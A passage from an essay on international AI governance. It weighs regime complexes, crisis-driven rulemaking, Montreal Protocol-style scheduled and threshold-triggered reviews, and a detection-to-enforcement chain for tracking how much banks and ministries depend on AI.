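Dividing the work by function helps explain why one organisation would struggle to do everything. Ho and colleagues want the governance organisation to concentrate on advanced systems that pose global risks, because billions of people already use AI and it couldn't oversee them all. That focus is sensible for accidents and misuse, but it would leave out a bank using a three-year-old model. The division therefore helps with diffuse risk only if somebody has the job of tracking how far people depend on AI.

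Klein and Patrick expect a "regime complex", meaning a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. This would let governments work on several problems at once and choose different members for each. They could also start with voluntary rules where a treaty isn't feasible. The drawbacks are gaps, duplicated work and confusion over who is accountable. Rival powers may also set up competing bodies.

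Choosing members separately for each problem is especially useful in the test case. The sixty governments would not need permission from Washington or Beijing to test whether their own loan officers still catch a model's mistakes. But limits on automated research require the home states to take part. If a single treaty covered both, the home states could delay the tests for years to avoid the limits.

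Regime complexes have a discouraging record on slow, diffuse harm, though. Klein and Patrick give the example of climate change, which is governed by treaties, a scientific panel, funds, development banks and networks of cities. Global emissions are higher now than when the scientific panel began work in 1988. A single climate organisation might have done no better, because governments disagree about who should pay. Cihon and colleagues make the same point about AI, where rivalry between states may be the obstacle whether there is one institution or several.

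Having several bodies also lets governments forum-shop, taking a subject to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved trade rules on patents and copyright from a UN development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners have occasionally done the same, as when they left a deadlocked UN forum and got a treaty banning landmines. But most of the successful examples come from the United States, so a choice of forums would probably help a home state more than it would help the sixty governments.

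In 2020, Cihon and colleagues recommended regularly checking whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. There are many more bodies now, and none measures how well people could manage without AI.

### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, suggests that better institutional design won't achieve much for now. It argues that binding global rules on AI may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. For example, governments agreed on nuclear safety conventions after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and tightened banking rules after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The paper does not present a crisis as desirable, and calls preparing for one second best.

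Not every crisis produces lasting rules. The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, experts broadly understood how it had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. Covid-19 was at least as serious, but governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization couldn't make them cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, harms the major powers equally, and falls in a field that already has respected experts and ways to coordinate.

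Diffuse AI risk does badly on every criterion. The home states profit from other countries' dependence, at least at first. Nobody can say which decision caused the harm, and the effects are spread across banking, public contracts and research, which have separate experts and regulators. If rules have to wait for a crisis, the test case has no rules for ten years, and by then the finance minister can't find the staff to carry them out.

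Advocates of rules on slow AI risk could still use a different kind of crisis to get them adopted. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance, in sections that governments can adopt separately. American negotiators drafted an amendment on HFCs years before countries accepted one. A draft agreement on AI incidents could likewise include a short section requiring yearly figures on how often staff catch a model's mistakes. After a large AI-driven cyberattack, governments might adopt the whole package, or they might drop that section as irrelevant to preventing another attack.

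Dependence can also cause small crises. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and the attack exposed years of neglected maintenance within hours. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, though little changed internationally. In the test case, an outage at one of the five developers could similarly show which banks could still make loans.

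Governments can test their reliance on AI before an outage happens. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest tabletop exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis. A ministry could go further and switch its models off for a day each year, with safeguards for urgent work. If it couldn't award any contracts that day, its minister could easily explain the problem to parliament.

### Reviews that need no incident

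An agreement can also schedule reviews in advance, so that they don't depend on bad news. The ozone treaty, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), requires its members to reassess their limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment, and each member must report its production and trade every year. If members can't reach consensus on tightening a limit, they can, as a last resort, bind everyone by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice.

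These reviews led to much stricter limits. The 1987 text required richer members to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. They have adjusted limits at seven meetings in all, mostly to tighten them. Scientists have calculated that under the original limits, ozone-destroying chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere.

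Ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from WMO, the UN's weather agency. WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. Those dates come from the 2022 assessment. The next one is due on 31 December 2026, according to a timetable from NOAA, the American atmospheric agency.

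The treaty's quick procedure works only for chemicals already on its list. To add HFCs, the members needed a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. WMO counted 164 that had done so. An AI agreement with the same procedure could quickly tighten a limit on an indicator that governments already reported, but it could not add a new indicator that way. Its first list of indicators should therefore be broad and include some that look unimportant at the time.

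The voting rule would also need changing. An earlier version, which UNEP (the UN's environment agency) reproduces, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power in the same way, the United States could block any change alone, since it has about three quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Under an equivalent of the current rule, a change would need a majority of home states and a majority of all other states, so if there were only two home states, each would have a veto. Drafters could avoid this by putting chip-making countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea in the same group as the home states.

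Four years may be too long to wait if AI research speeds up, so a review should also start when an indicator passes an agreed threshold. Bank regulators already use a similar system. Since the financial crisis, they have scored the largest banks every year on features such as size, links to other banks and how hard their services would be to replace. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Regulators don't have to show that the bank did anything wrong. They could score AI developers similarly, by how many banks and ministries would struggle to replace their models.

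Suppose the sixty governments agree to start a review if loan officers catch fewer than 60 per cent of the errors that supervisors plant. The threshold is only a guess, but a rough one is better than none. In the test case, the rate falls from 80 per cent in the second year to 35 per cent in the fourth. If it falls steadily, it reaches 57.5 per cent in the third year, and the review starts while most of the experienced staff still work there.

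Thresholds give people a reason to cheat. Some large banks reduce certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators take the figures for their scores, and supervisors would have to plant errors at unpredictable times to prevent similar cheating. A review can also start on time and achieve nothing because members can't agree. One remedy is to change what happens in that case. Under the WTO's rules since 1995, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. An AI review could likewise end in a temporary rule that stayed in force until members voted to remove it. But an automatic procedure still needs staff, as the WTO's missing judges show, so members would have to settle the budget and appointments in advance.

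### From detection to enforcement

Governments could combine these institutions in a chain. The UN's scientific panel would detect a trend, a standard-setting body would turn the finding into a rule, and national regulators and the EU would enforce it. The Security Council would be the last resort.

Detection is the hardest stage for a home state to stop, because the panel depends on other people's figures and the sixty governments could produce them for their own banks and ministries. Those governments could also stop detection by never collecting the figures, perhaps because they feared embarrassment. A few willing governments could restart it by publishing their own results, which the panel could then cover in a brief without waiting for its yearly report. Home states could more easily block figures on AI research, by letting developers keep them secret. The best sources would then be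 assessors inside the companies and, for models sold in Europe, the AI Office.

To turn a finding into a rule, governments would first have to create the standard-setting body. If its core members decided by consensus, any one of them could block a standard. A fixed review date would put the subject back on the agenda but wouldn't guarantee agreement. Meanwhile, a coalition of buyers could adopt the standard for its own banks and require developers to meet it as a condition of sale. Other countries could join later. World trade rules developed roughly this way, as separate agreements gradually came together in the WTO, but Cihon and colleagues point out that this took decades.

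Each country's supervisors handle enforcement against the banks. A finance ministry could stop the supervisors if it thought training loan officers cost too much, though pressure from foreign lenders after a grey listing might change its mind. The home states and the EU handle enforcement against developers. A home state could refuse to act for fear of losing its lead in AI, but it might reconsider if the other home state adopted the same limit or if large markets bought only from developers that complied. The EU could act alone, but a court case or American trade threats could delay it.

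At the last stage, either home state could veto a Security Council order. The Council found a way around this problem when it lifted sanctions on Iran in 2015. The sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The home states could accept a similar resolution on AI during the quiet years, under which a pause in automated research would begin after a complaint unless the Council voted against it. They show no sign of wanting one. Russia and China also refused to recognise the return of the Iran sanctions, so even this procedure can't guarantee compliance.

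A chain like this is more fragile than the usual case for several institutions suggests, because each body depends on the one before it. Cihon and colleagues' observation that a decentralised system collapses only if all its parts fail at once applies to bodies that can stand in for each other. If each of the four stages had a 70 per cent chance of working, the whole chain would work only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). Adding a backup to each stage that worked in half the cases where the main body failed would raise each stage's chance to 85 per cent and the chain's to 52 per cent.

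These figures are illustrative and assume that the stages fail independently. In practice, if Washington or Beijing opposed a limit on automated research, it could withhold the data, object to the standard, decline to enforce it and veto any order, all for the same reason. The rules for banks and ministries are much less exposed to this problem, because the sixty governments could collect the data, agree on a standard and enforce it without either home state's cooperation.
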